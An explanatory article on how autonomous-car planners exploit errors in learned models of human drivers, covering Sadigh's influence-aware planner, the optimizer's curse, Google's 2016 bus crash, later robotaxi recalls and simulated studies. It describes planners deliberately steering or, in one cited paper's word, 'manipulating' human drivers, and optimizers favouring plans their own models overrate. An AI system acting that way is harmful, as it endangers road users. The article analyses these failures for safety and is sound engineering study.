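# Planners that exploit errors in their own learned models of human response

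## How planning with a model of human response finds the model's errors

A robot that works among people uses a planner to compare possible actions and pick the one with the highest predicted value. That value often depends on what somebody else does next, so the planner needs a human-response model, which predicts what a person will do given the situation and the robot's own planned actions. Engineers usually fit such a model to recordings of human behaviour. In influence-aware planning, the robot takes into account its predicted effect on people's actions when it chooses its own. For example, an automated car can start merging before there is a gap because it predicts that the driver behind will open one.

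Every model of people has errors, and they matter more than their average size suggests because a planner picks the plan its model ranks highest. For example, a merge might only work if the driver behind brakes. An error that overstates how readily that driver brakes moves the merge up the ranking, while one that understates it moves the merge down, and the car never tries it. The top-ranked plan is therefore disproportionately likely to be one that the model overrates. Choosing a plan because the model overrates it is called model exploitation, a term that describes a result of optimization and doesn't imply intent.

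### A planner that works through the other driver

*Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, by Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), describes the planner that later work on the subject keeps returning to. Automated cars had traditionally predicted where other drivers would go and stayed out of their way, which the researchers thought made their driving "defensive and opaque". (In the longer journal version, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) grant that the older approach is physically safe.) In a poster by Sadigh and colleagues, a car that treats the human driver as a moving obstacle merges behind, while a car that includes the driver's response in its plan merges ahead because the model predicts that the driver will brake.

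The planning problem has two layers. Write `u_R` for the car's sequence of controls (steering and acceleration) over a short stretch of time, and `u_H` for the human driver's. Each party has a reward function, a formula that scores how well things go for it: `R_R` for the car (the robot) and `R_H` for the human. Leaving the starting positions and speeds out of the notation, the human-response model is

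`u_H*(u_R) = the u_H that maximizes R_H(u_R, u_H)`

and the planner solves

`u_R* = the u_R that maximizes R_R(u_R, u_H*(u_R))`.

The planner must compute the driver's best reply to each candidate plan before it can score that plan. Researchers call the problem nested because the maximization over plans contains the maximization over the driver's replies.

Here, inverse reinforcement learning supplies the human's reward function by finding a set of weights that would make recorded driving look close to optimal. The weights apply to features that a designer picks in advance, such as keeping clear of other cars and holding a good speed.

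A more accurate model would have the car and the driver each reason about the other. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, the doctoral dissertation that sets out the 2016 planner in full, rejects that model because the computation is prohibitive and because people do not solve games in their heads as they drive. The planner instead has the car move first and the human respond, as if the driver knew the car's plan for the next few moments. Lazar, Chandrasekher and colleagues (2018), in *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People*, reused the planner so that automated cars could get human drivers to make room for convoys. They remark that optimizing the car's reward can implicitly "manipulate" what the human driver does.

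How the search runs matters for what follows. The planner does not score a fixed menu of plans. It starts from one plan and adjusts it repeatedly in whichever direction raises the predicted reward, and that direction has two parts:

`change in R_R = direct effect of u_R + (effect of u_H on R_R) × (change in u_H* per change in u_R)`.

The last factor measures how much the modelled driver's reply changes when the car's plan changes slightly. Sadigh obtains it by implicit differentiation. At the driver's best reply, the slope of `R_H` with respect to `u_H` is zero, and it must stay zero as the car's plan changes, which determines how the reply changes. The search therefore pushes the car's plan towards whatever makes the modelled driver do more of what suits the car. If the modelled driver is more accommodating than the real one, the search moves towards plans that rely on that extra accommodation.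 The car then executes only the first step of the plan, observes what the driver did, and plans again.

### What ten drivers did

Sadigh reports that the researchers tested the planner on ten licensed drivers, each with at least two years' experience, in a two-dimensional simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. In the control condition, the automated car's reward covered collision avoidance and speed. In the experimental condition, it also included a term for some effect on the human driver, and the planner found its own way to produce that effect. The car merged in front of the driver to slow them down, and it occupied two lanes to move them sideways, leaving only the third free. At an intersection, it backed up slightly to get the driver to cross first.

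All three worked. Drivers went significantly slower when the car planned for that (F(1,160) = 228.54, p < 0.0001), moved left or right as intended (F(2,227) = 55.58, p < 0.0001), and crossed first more often (χ²(1,129) = 106.41, p < 0.0001). These effects are strong, but they come from repeated trials with ten people in a simple simulator. Drivers may give way more easily in a simulator, where a collision harms no one, than on a road.

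The study shows that a car can influence drivers by planning this way, but it provides much less evidence about how far the planner can trust its predictions. It tested whether behaviour moved in the intended direction, and the average could shift clearly even if a good number of individual drivers did not cooperate. In the slowing-down scenario, Sadigh also plotted a simulated driver who matched the model perfectly, as the ideal case for the car. The real drivers moved towards that curve without matching it. Sadigh writes in the dissertation that some drivers are more aggressive than the learned model and "would not actually brake when the car merges in front of them".

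### Selection is enough by itself

A planner can systematically overestimate the results of the actions it chooses, even when its model of human response is unbiased. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) explains this for decision analysis, which involves estimating the value of several alternatives and choosing the best. The optimizer's curse is that the option with the highest estimated value tends to be overestimated, even when the estimates are unbiased on average.

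Smith and Winkler give a simple example with three alternatives, each truly worth zero. An analyst estimates each one independently, with an error drawn from a standard normal distribution (mean zero, standard deviation one). The average error is zero for any alternative named beforehand, but the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks that alternative should expect to be disappointed by that amount. The gap grows with the number of options because there are more chances for a large overestimate, even though each estimate is as accurate as before. On average, the highest estimate is too high by about 1.54 with 10 options, 2.51 with 100, and 3.24 with 1,000.

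Expected disappointment is greatest when the options are equally good and shrinks as their true values move further apart. Smith and Winkler confirmed this pattern in a February 2007 correction that replaced some miscalculated figures in their original paper. When one option is far better than the rest, it is usually chosen because of its true value, so the error in its estimate is close to an ordinary one.

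Two merges that begin a tenth of a second apart have nearly the same prediction and nearly the same error, so a car's planner that considers 1,000 trajectories does not get 1,000 independent draws. The figures above therefore show the direction of the effect but would exaggerate its size if applied directly to a road. However, a planner that uses gradients is not limited to 1,000 candidates, and it can keep adjusting a plan for as long as the model's predicted outcome improves.

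Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". In the simplest version, the true values of the options vary around a common average with variance τ², and the estimates have errors with variance σ². Each estimate is moved towards the average until only a fraction τ²/(τ² + σ²) of its original distance remains. In the example with three worthless alternatives, τ² is zero, so every estimate shrinks to the average and the disappointment disappears. The remedy is difficult to apply to a car because it requires a value of σ² for each plan, and nobody has measured how wrong the model is likely to be for an unusual manoeuvre near an unfamiliar driver.

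### One merge, with numbers

For example, an automated car may need to merge into a lane where another driver might not yield. Merging gains 10 points if the driver yields and loses 100 if the driver doesn't, while waiting gives 0. If the driver yields with probability p, merging is worth 10p − 100(1 − p), or 110p − 100, points on average. This is positive only when p is above 100/110, about 0.909.

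Now suppose the true probability is 0.80 at every encounter. The model's estimate is 0.65 half the time and 0.95 the other half, because of something unrelated to the driver, such as sensor noise. The estimates average 0.80, so the model is unbiased.

| Model's estimate | Predicted value of merging | What the planner does | True average value of that choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | −28.5 | waits | 0 |
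| 0.95 | +4.5 | merges | −12 |

The planner merges only when the estimate is high. It predicts a gain of 4.5 each time and gets a loss of 12. Over 100 encounters it makes about 50 merges, with a predicted total of +225 and an actual total of about −600. The low estimates are just as wrong as the high ones, but they don't offset these losses because the car waits when the estimate is low. A cruder model that always output 0.80 would have kept the car out of the lane, for a total of zero.

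The gap between predicted and actual results depends heavily on the lopsided stakes. If a success gained 10 and a failure lost only 10, merging would have a positive expected value whenever p was above 0.5. Both estimates would exceed that threshold, so the car would merge every time, and the average prediction would equal the average result (+6). The model would make the same errors, but they would no longer determine when the car merges. With the original stakes, the threshold is above the true probability, so the car merges only when an error makes its estimate too high. The stakes in safety-critical driving are much more like the original ones.

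The same estimates could also be correct. Suppose the model can tell drivers apart, and half of them yield 95% of the time while the other half yield 65% of the time. The estimates are identical and the average is still 0.80, but now the planner is right to merge when the estimate is 0.95, and it actually earns 4.5 points. The planner is good if the spread in the model's estimates reflects real differences between drivers and dangerous if the spread is noise, even though the model's average accuracy is the same in both cases.

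The 2016 planner is cruder than the one in this example because it plans against only the most likely human response, a simplification that Sadigh lists among the things to improve. In the toy merge, the driver's most likely response is to yield, with a true probability of 0.80. A planner that treated yielding as certain would value merging at the full 10 points, merge at every encounter, and lose 12 points on average each time, even with no estimation error.

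### Random error, misspecification and shift

The variation between 0.65 and 0.95 is random error. It comes from limited data or noisy measurement, it has no consistent direction, and more data or averaging reduces it. Human-response models also have two other kinds of error that are harder to remove.

A model of human behavior is misspecified when its assumptions differ from how people behave in a way that no setting of its parameters can fix. In *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, a study of human-robot interaction, Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) write that real people will not act as models of the 2016 kind predict for any choice of weights. Sadigh gives some of the reasons. A driver's true reward may not be a weighted sum of features, or the designers may have left a feature out. For example, a driver may speed up to close a gap because the car trying to enter it is annoying.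 If the model's features are speed, lane-keeping and distance to other cars, no weighting of them represents annoyance, and more recordings will only make the estimates of the best-fitting weights more precise. Misspecification is worse for a planner than noise in one respect, because it makes the model overrate the same plan every time the situation recurs, while noise makes it overrate a different plan each time.

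Some differences between drivers are not misspecification, because the planner can estimate them from how a driver responds. In a follow-up to the first study, Sadigh had the car nudge towards a driver's lane and observe the reaction, to estimate whether the driver was attentive or distracted. Eight people drove while either paying attention to the road or playing a game on a phone. The average probability that the system assigned to "attentive" was 0.66 when they were paying attention and 0.34 when they were playing the game. But this kind of estimate can only choose among the driver types in the model. The system classifies an irritable driver who fits neither type as whichever is the closer match, and the planner then acts on that classification.

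Distribution shift, the remaining source of error, is a difference between the situations a model was trained or checked on and those in which it is used. Planning itself produces this shift. Sadigh learned the driver model from people driving in a simulator among automated cars that followed precomputed routes and made no attempt to influence them. The planner then used the model to choose manoeuvres meant to provoke a reaction. The model carried over well enough for the drivers to respond in the intended direction, presumably because people want to avoid collisions in both settings. Other models are not guaranteed to carry over as well. Even recordings with plenty of merges show how people responded when a human driver chose the moment, and they may respond differently when a machine imposes it.

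Errors of this sort also build up over time. Swamy and colleagues, drawing on earlier theory, note that a model with a test error rate of ε can make errors of order εT² when a system rolls it forward over T steps. The term is squared because one wrong prediction can put the imagined traffic into a state that real traffic would not have reached, where the model may have no relevant data. In the worst case, a first mistake at step t makes all T − t later predictions wrong too. If the model encountered only states similar to its training data, it would make about εT mistakes. With an error rate of 1% and 20 steps, that is 0.2 mistakes per forecast, compared with about 2.1 in the worst case. The worst case is an upper limit, and real models often do better. Replanning after every step also helps, since the car keeps replacing imagined traffic with observed traffic. It helps least in the middle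 of a merge, when the front of the car is already in the other lane by the time the car observes that the driver has not braked.

The three errors can occur in any combination. A misspecified model can fit ordinary traffic very well, because most drivers keep their distance and hold their speed most of the time. Its missing feature may affect its predictions only when a car cuts in close. People would then first notice the error in the manoeuvres the planner prefers.

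### Checking the plans that the planner chose

Engineers should therefore compare predicted with actual yielding on the merges the planner chose, and keep that comparison separate from the model's accuracy on all recorded traffic.

In the worked example, the model looks perfect across all encounters, because its average estimate is 80% and drivers yield 80% of the time. But across 100 merges that the planner chose, the model predicts 95 yields and about 80 happen. This error can show up within 20 chosen merges, where the model predicts one failure to yield and four happen on average. If the 95% estimate were right, four or more failures would occur in only about 1.6% of such runs.

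A more careful test on recorded traffic would catch part of this. Engineers could group the model's predictions by size and check whether drivers yield 95% of the time when the model's estimate is 0.95. In the example, they would find that drivers yield only 80% of the time, which would reveal the noise in the estimates. The test still fails under distribution shift, because the planner's manoeuvres appear only in the plans it chooses, not in the recordings.

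Overall accuracy can also mislead by counting errors that don't affect the plan. In an early version of their experiment, Swamy and colleagues had a robot car try to get the driver ahead to move out of its lane, and found that most wrong predictions still led to the correct plan. A team that spends its time removing such errors will improve its accuracy figures without making merges any safer.

The drawback of the test is that every failure is a near miss or a crash. Sadigh offers a way to check a chosen plan before anyone drives it. It holds the car's plan fixed and searches for the human actions that would be worst for the car, considering only actions that are optimal under some reward function within a distance δ of the learned one. Sadigh proves that this is the same as allowing any human action whose learned reward is less than 2δ below the maximum. In a simulated lane change, the plan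 stopped being safe at δ = 0.11. In a simulated intersection crossing, the plan stopped being safe at 0.025, and at 0.05 the two cars collided, although the plan was collision-free under the learned model. To estimate a realistic δ, Sadigh asked a person 100 times which of two trajectories they preferred, and settled on 0.1. At that value, the lane change was safe but the intersection plan was not.

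That result holds only if people's stated preferences are a fair guide to how they drive, and according to the dissertation they may not be. It also comes from a worst-case search, so it doesn't estimate how often a real driver would respond in the damaging way. Only records of the planner's own merges can provide that estimate. Once engineers retrain the model on its failures, the planner chooses different merges, so they have to collect new records and restart the count.

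## Google's 2016 collision with a bus that was expected to yield

On 14 February 2016, a self-driving Lexus that Google was testing in Mountain View, California, moved into the path of a public bus because its software predicted that the bus would give way. The bus kept going and the Lexus hit its side. Nobody was hurt. Like the merge in the worked example, the plan could only succeed if another driver yielded.

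Google filed a report on the crash with California's Department of Motor Vehicles, and SiliconANGLE's *It had to happen eventually* (2016) reprinted long passages of it. Google also discussed the crash in a monthly report on its cars, Waymo's *Scenes from the streets* (2016). Google's self-driving project became the company Waymo later that year.

### Three seconds on El Camino Real

The Lexus was driving itself east on El Camino Real, which has three lanes in each direction, and was about to turn right into Castro Street. The right-hand lane was wide enough for two lines of traffic. According to the accident report, the car signalled and moved to the right-hand side of the lane to pass vehicles waiting at a red light to go straight. It stopped when sandbags around a storm drain blocked its way. When the light turned green, the waiting traffic began to pass on its left. The Lexus let a few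 cars go by, then started to angle back towards the centre of the lane as the bus approached from behind. About three seconds later, it touched the side of the bus. The Lexus was moving at about 2 mph and the bus at about 15 mph.

Pritchard (2016) reported in *Video shows Google self-driving car hit bus* that cameras on the bus showed little more than a car's length between the bus and the vehicle in front of it. At 15 mph, a bus covers about 66 feet in three seconds, and part of that distance carried its front end past the Lexus, so the bus driver had little room to notice the car moving, react and brake. A spokeswoman for the transit agency said that "the bus doesn't stop in an instant" in The Mercury News' *Google self-driving car hits public bus near Mountain View headquarters* (2016).

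Google's software had detected the bus but, according to the Waymo report, "predicted that it would yield to us because we were ahead of it". At a conference the following month, Chris Urmson, who led the project, added that the software had estimated that the bus did not have enough space to get past and so assumed that its driver would stop, as CIO's *Google explains why its self-driving car crashed into that bus* recounts. The bus driver saw plenty of room, according to Urmson's account in Business Insider's *Google's self-driving car hit a bus*. If both accounts are right, the software wrongly predicted what the driver would do because its estimate of the gap was narrower than the driver's.

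The test driver in the Lexus, who was watching the bus in the mirror, also expected it to slow or stop and did not take over. The bus driver probably assumed that the Lexus would stay put, since it had been standing behind sandbags while several other vehicles went past. Google wrote that it could "imagine" the driver assuming this, which is a reasonable guess.

### The change that had put the car at the kerb

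Google's cars used to stay in the middle of a wide lane while waiting to turn right, which held up the traffic behind them. Several weeks before the crash, Google gave them the ability to hug the right-hand side, as human drivers do, so that other traffic could pass. Under the old behaviour, the Lexus would probably have waited in the middle of the lane with the bus behind it, and would not have needed to rejoin a moving line of traffic.

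The change put the car in a position where predicting whether others would yield mattered more, but as far as Google's account goes, it did not affect how the software made that prediction. A rule of thumb that the vehicle behind gives way to the vehicle ahead works well when both are moving in a line, but is less dependable when the vehicle ahead has been standing at the kerb. This looks like distribution shift, but Google has not published the data or rules behind the prediction, so this explanation is only plausible.

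Frequent replanning did not prevent the crash either. According to CIO, Google's cars made predictions ten times a second, enough for about 30 updates in the three seconds before contact. A car moving at 2 mph can brake to a stop in about a foot. Urmson told Pritchard, in *Google self-driving car strikes bus on California street* (2016), that "there was some momentum involved" once the car had begun to pull out, but at that speed the car's own momentum was slight. Google's public statements do not establish whether the software kept predicting that the bus would yield until it was too late, or revised the prediction but did not stop the car in time.

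### A repair for buses and large vehicles

Google's engineers reviewed the crash and thousands of variations on it in a simulator. They then changed the software to predict that buses and other large vehicles would yield less often than other vehicles. Motor Authority's *Google explains how its autonomous Lexus ran into a bus* reports that Urmson also said Google would add 3,500 new tests.

Lowering the estimated probability that a bus yields from 0.95 to 0.85 reduces the predicted value of merging in front of it from +4.5 to −6.5, using the stakes from the earlier worked example, so the car waits. Google published no probabilities, so these figures are illustrative. The adjustment is sensible because a bus is hard to stop quickly and its driver has passengers to think about.

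But the bus driver may not have kept going because of the size of the bus. If the driver assumed that a car standing at the kerb would stay there, the driver of a small hatchback could assume the same, and the repair does not change the estimated chance that a hatchback will yield. Nor does it correct any error in judging whether another vehicle has room to pass. The planner will still tend to act on whichever estimates remain too high. In its account, Google does not mention requiring the car to wait for signs that another vehicle is slowing before moving into its path, which would have helped with vehicles of any size.

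Engineers can use simulation to confirm that a repair like this one makes the car wait when a simulated bus keeps going. But the simulated drivers behave as the engineers have programmed them to, so these tests can't show how often real bus drivers keep going.

Even a narrow repair may not fix the intended problem. A school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 occasions in the 2025–26 school year on which Waymo's robotaxis illegally passed school buses. Five came after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem, according to The Robot Report. That failure concerned a traffic rule rather than a prediction of yielding, but it is a reason to check how the cars behave on the road after a repair.

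### Was it model exploitation?

The Lexus moved because its software wrongly predicted that the bus would yield. Google's fix suggests that its engineers thought the software overestimated how likely large vehicles were to yield, rather than that this driver was an exception. Both points are consistent with model exploitation.

Public accounts of the collision do not establish that the planner exploited an error in a learned model of human response, because nobody outside Google knows how it chose the move. The planner that Sadigh and colleagues described in the same year searches for movements that will change what the other driver does. CIO's summary of Urmson's talk describes a simpler process, in which the car assesses the situation, generates a trajectory and checks whether it needs to slow down. Google's software did predict that the bus would yield because the Lexus was ahead, but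 it could have made that prediction from a fixed rule, without comparing how the bus would respond to different movements.

A planner can also exploit errors without searching over how its own actions influence others, as in the worked example. Checking whether that happened here would require comparing predicted with actual yielding each time Google's software chose to pull out, but Google published one failure and no totals. Even if the software's predictions were accurate, pulling out at a predicted 99% chance of yielding would fail about once in every hundred attempts.

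The test driver saw the bus in the mirror and also expected it to yield, so the prediction can't have looked absurd from inside the car. Because the driver reached this conclusion without a trajectory optimizer, an ordinary misjudgement by the software is more believable. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Google is the only source for what the driver thought, and human drivers who pull out whenever they feel confident will also do so disproportionately often when they are overconfident. The crash is a clear case of a plan that depended on a false prediction of yielding, but the public evidence does not show whether the way the planner chose plans made such a failure more likely.

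### Wrong predictions in later recalls

In the United States, companies report safety defects in self-driving software to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) as recalls, even when they have already installed a software update to fix them. In some of these filings, the stated cause is a wrong prediction of what another road user would do. The companies write the filings themselves and describe the cause only briefly.

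A driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was involved in a crash in San Francisco on 3 June 2022. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), the car was turning left across oncoming traffic as another vehicle approached at about 40 mph in a lane for buses and right turns, where the limit was 25 mph. The software predicted that this vehicle would turn right, into the Cruise car's path, and braked hard. The other driver went straight and hit the rear of the stopped car. Shepardson (2022) reported in *GM's Cruise unit recalls and revises self-driving software after crash* that the crash injured two people.

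Cruise's software wrongly predicted the other vehicle's path, not its response to the Cruise car. It also expected danger, whereas Google's software had expected the bus to yield. Even so, braking in the middle of the junction was a good plan only if the other vehicle turned, and Cruise concluded that its updated software would have chosen a different path and avoided the crash. The police report put most of the blame on the speeding driver. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022) adds that the company filed the recall at NHTSA's suggestion.

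Cruise reported that this was the only such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns across oncoming traffic. Google's account gives no comparable total. Cruise's figure is reassuring about left turns as a whole, but most of them presumably involved no speeding vehicle in a turning lane, so it does not show how often the software was right when it braked for a predicted turn of this kind.

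In Cruise's second case, on 23 March 2023, an articulated San Francisco bus (one with two sections joined by a pivot) pulled out of a stop ahead of a Cruise car. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software first detected both sections, but the rear section then hid the front one. When the bus slowed, the software inferred that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear would follow it, so the car braked too late and ran into the back of the bus. The error concerned only the bus's own motion. As in Google's case, a recent change had helped cause the crash. Cruise had introduced the faulty part of the software that January, and it updated all its affected vehicles, about 300, two days after the collision.

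Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, reported almost the reverse of Google's error. On 8 April 2025, a passenger car in Las Vegas approached the lane of an empty Zoox robotaxi from the side. The robotaxi slowed and steered right. The other car stopped, "fully yielding to the Zoox robotaxi", according to a company statement in James (2025), *Zoox issues software recall following Las Vegas incident*. The robotaxi braked hard but still hit the car. Nobody was hurt. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) attributes the collision to an "inaccurately confident prediction" that a vehicle creeping out of a driveway will continue into the robotaxi's lane. At speeds above 40 mph, the robotaxi could plan its path around that prediction and then be unable to avoid a collision if the vehicle stopped.

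The recall filing describes this as an error in predicting the other car's motion. Zoox's statement implies that the software also mispredicted a response, because the driver stopped to give way and the software had predicted that the car would keep coming. Google's software had predicted too much yielding and Zoox's predicted too little, so making a car's software predict less yielding is not safe in every situation. The car would pull out more cautiously, but it could also swerve around a vehicle that is about to stop.

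Most of the other recent robotaxi recalls have different causes. In 2026, Waymo recalled software over flooded roads (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026) and freeway construction zones (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026), and Zoox recalled software over heavy smoke (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044*, 2026).

An August 2026 recall by Avride, another self-driving company, involves the manoeuvre closest to the one in Mountain View. Avride's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) covers 223 test vehicles whose software could merge or veer into an adjacent lane without yielding to a vehicle already there. NHTSA had opened an investigation in May, citing 21 incidents. Avride attributes the problem to "inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence" but doesn't explain what the confidence referred to. The software may have wrongly predicted that other drivers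 would make room, or it may have misjudged where they were, so the recall doesn't establish an error about yielding. Avride's remedy restricts the manoeuvres and blocks a lane change whenever the software identifies a potential conflict. This covers vehicles of every size but still depends on the software recognizing the conflict.

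## Simulated merges against drivers who break the model's assumptions

Public accounts of road crashes rarely show which plans the car's software compared before choosing one. In a simulation, researchers program both the car and the other driver, so they know exactly how that driver departs from the car's model of human response. They can also rerun the same merge with a different driver.

### A driver who knows the car's plan

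The 2016 planner by Sadigh and colleagues assumes the driver already knows the car's plan. Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, object that drivers can't observe a plan or predict it exactly, except over very short periods. The model also assumes the driver accepts the plan as fixed and adapts to it. A real driver who sees a car edging over can speed up to close the gap, forcing the car to adapt instead. *Resolving Conflict in Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (2020) similarly argues that without direct communication and an agreed protocol, two vehicles have no practical way to settle which leads and which follows.

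The planner that Fisac and colleagues propose has two levels. The upper level looks five seconds ahead in half-second steps, using a simplified description of how the vehicles move. It starts at the end of the five seconds and works backwards. For each combination of positions and speeds on a grid, it finds the car's best action, given how the driver is likely to reply to that one action. The modelled driver therefore reacts to what the car is doing now, and the car can react in turn. The lower level plans the next half second in detail and scores each short plan as

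`reward over the next 0.5 s + upper-level value of the position the plan ends in`.

On a simulated two-lane highway, the lower level alone completed an easy merge but not the harder manoeuvres. In one, the car passed the human driver without merging in front, and in another it stayed behind. With the upper level added, the car overtook and merged in front in both.

That improvement could have come just from looking further ahead. To check, Fisac and colleagues gave the lower-level planner a two-second horizon and several starting guesses, which made it too slow to run in real time. It still failed to overtake, even when the simulated driver knew its plan. They then tried a driver who held a constant 24 m/s on a highway where the usual speed was about 30 m/s. The planner's car had to brake abruptly to avoid a collision, and it stayed behind. At each step, the planner predicted that the driver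 would accelerate as hard as possible for the next second, but the driver never did. Replanning updated the positions of the two cars but not the assumption about the driver, so the planner kept making the same wrong prediction.

In another test, Fisac and colleagues isolated the effect of the influence term, the part of the search that counts how the driver's response would change with the plan. They normally left this term out. When they included it, both versions of their two-level car tried to move into the left lane before they had passed the human driver, and collided. Nothing else about the merge had changed, so this is strong evidence that the search had found a plan that depended on the driver accommodating the car, which the driver didn't do. In some other situations the term made no difference. Fisac and colleagues recommend leaving it out for these manoeuvres, partly because it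 takes a lot of computation.

They blame the collision on modelling the driver as a pure follower who anticipates the car's plan. That may not be the whole explanation, because their simulated driver accurately foresaw the car's next half second. They also tested only a few scenarios with one programmed driver, and don't report a failure rate.

Fisac and colleagues also varied model confidence. The upper level doesn't assume that the driver always picks the best reply. It gives each possible action a probability:

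`P(action) is proportional to exp(β × value of the action to the driver)`.

A high β means the driver nearly always takes the model's top-rated action, while β = 0 makes every action equally likely. In this study β stayed fixed regardless of what the driver did. At β = 1 the car overtook, and at values below 0.3 it stayed behind.

Suppose that making room is worth 3 points more to the driver than holding position, and that these are the driver's only options. The model predicts that the driver will make room 95% of the time at β = 1, but only 71% of the time at β = 0.3. With the stakes of the earlier worked example (a gain of 10 or a loss of 100), this lowers the predicted value of merging from about +5 to about −22, even though the driver is the same. If the designer sets β too high, every plan will rest on overconfident predictions, while too low a value will produce a car that rarely overtakes.

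### Three ways to learn one merge

Swamy and colleagues asked how much a robot gains from assuming that people pursue goals, compared with learning their behaviour from data alone. They designed a merge in which the best plan depends on influencing another driver. The automated car starts in the middle lane of a three-lane road. Ahead of it, two trucks occupy the middle and right lanes, so the left lane is the only way past. A human-driven car approaches from behind in the left or middle lane. The automated car can let that car pass and merge behind it, or merge in front and rely on the driver to slow down. Merging in front earns considerably more reward because the automated car makes less forward progress if it waits.

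The simulated driver in this experiment is a program that plans five steps ahead, taking into account distance from other cars, distance from the lane edges, forward progress, smooth control and staying on the road. Swamy and colleagues compared three ways for the car to learn to deal with this driver.

The first method uses a reward-based model like the one in the 2016 planner, which Swamy and colleagues call a "theory of mind". In the first round of tests, this model had the right features and only their weights had to be learned. Its assumption that the driver knows the car's plan was also correct. The second method uses a black-box model, a neural network that predicts what the driver will do from recent movements and a candidate plan, with no built-in assumptions about what drivers want. The planner searches for its best plan the same way with both models. The third method, model-free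 learning, tries actions, observes the reward and adjusts the car's behaviour directly, without predicting what the driver will do.

Model-free learning used several orders of magnitude more data than the other two and still didn't match them. Swamy and colleagues suggest that it did worse because it had no model of how the cars move, so it couldn't plan ahead, and because the merge requires precise control. They left it out of the later tests.

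### Why the black-box planner never merged in front

Before the merge tests, Swamy and colleagues trained both models on recordings of the simulated human driving alone. The models then made very similar predictions but led to different plans. The reward-based planner merged in front from the start, while the black-box planner let the other driver pass.

This happened because the two models' predictions respond differently to changes in the car's plan. The recordings showed no drivers reacting to one another, so the neural network learned to predict the same human driving whatever the car did. The planner using it therefore found almost no benefit in influencing the driver. The reward-based model included a feature for avoiding collisions, which happened to get a positive weight when the model was fitted to the solo recordings. It could therefore predict that a driver would make room without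 any example of this in its training data.

Swamy and colleagues added recordings of the human driving near a car that kept a constant speed, where the car mildly influenced the human's driving. The extra data improved the reward-based planner but not the black-box planner, whose network apparently couldn't extrapolate from a driver adjusting slightly to a driver braking for a merge.

The black-box planner then gathered its own data by driving, retrained its model on the results and drove again. This failed too, because the planner began by waiting, so its new recordings showed a human passing a waiting car. The retrained model still gave it no reason to merge in front, so it never collected the data that would have changed the model's prediction.

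This is the opposite of the failure in the earlier worked example, where the car made bad merges because it overestimated yielding. Overestimates are easier to find because the car merges and the other driver's response shows that the prediction was wrong. If the car underestimates yielding, it waits and the other driver goes past, so nothing contradicts the model. Retraining on a planner's own experience therefore tends to correct optimism about other drivers but can leave pessimism in place indefinitely.

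The black-box planner improved only when Swamy and colleagues mixed in data from a car that already planned with the correct model of the human. According to their main text, it then matched the performance of the reward-based planner, using about ten times as much data. According to a figure caption in the same paper, however, this version still waited on average for the person to pass. No company has a correct model of human drivers with which to produce such data. Swamy and colleagues suggest instead using recordings of people merging in front of each other, or better exploration. On a public road, exploration would mean merging in front of people partly to find out whether they brake.

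The reward-based planner's success also depended on favorable starting conditions. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that, with different initial weights and recordings that contained no influence, it would have performed just like the black-box planners that got stuck.

### Eight altered drivers

In the next round, Swamy and colleagues changed the simulated human so that the reward-based model's assumptions were wrong.

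| Simulated driver | How it departs from the model |
|---|---|
| Obstructed view | Does not see cars in its blind spots |
| Lane prediction | Swerves out of its lane if the automated car angles slightly towards that lane |
| Short-sighted | Plans only one step ahead |
| Uneven distance | Minds a car alongside less than a car in its own lane |
| Limited control | Has half the usual limits on acceleration and turning |
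| Blind-spot protective | Dislikes having a car in its blind spot |
| Panicking | Has the same reduced limits, and stops at once if a car is less than two car-lengths behind |
| Aggressive | Seeks the position in front of the automated car instead of keeping its distance |

When both models could learn from the altered driver, the reward-based planner did better at first in every case. With enough data, the black-box planner caught up in most cases but didn't overtake it. When the models had learned only from the original driver, the reward-based planner still tended to do better with altered drivers.

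This robustness is only partly reassuring, because most of the altered drivers don't test the dangerous error, which is a driver who leaves less room than the model predicts. The short-sighted, limited-control and panicking drivers all went more slowly in this scene, which left the car more room, and the merge earned more reward with them than with the driver the model had assumed. The lane-prediction and blind-spot-protective drivers behaved much like the original, and both planners maintained their performance. The aggressive driver does test the dangerous error. Swamy and colleagues designed it to create dangerous situations for a planner with the reward-based model.

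### A wrong prediction that earned more reward

The reward-based model overestimated how much the aggressive driver would slow down, so the planner rated merging in front as the best plan and merged. This is model exploitation, but over the whole run the car still collected more reward than it did with the black-box planner, even when the black-box model was given more data.

The planner's second fault was its short planning horizon. Merging in front of an aggressive driver is a poor choice over the next few steps but has benefits later. With an accurate prediction, the planner would have counted the early drawback but not the later benefit, and the car would not have merged. It merged because the wrong prediction left out the drawback.

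The two faults can cancel out, as in this invented example. Suppose waiting scores 0, while merging in front of the driver loses 3 points within the planner's horizon and gains 5 after it, for a true total of +2. A planner with an accurate model calculates −3 for merging, so it waits. A planner whose model wrongly predicts that the driver will slow down calculates +1, so it merges and ends up with +2. If the later gain were only 2 points, the same wrong prediction would lead to the same merge, but the total would be −1. The planner can't distinguish the two cases because the later gain is beyond its horizon in both.

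This result suggests that model exploitation doesn't always make outcomes worse. An overrated plan can still be better than the alternatives, and in this scene a more accurate prediction would have led to less reward. Accuracy on the chosen plans is the right test of whether a model is overconfident, but it isn't enough to determine whether the car would do better with a different model.

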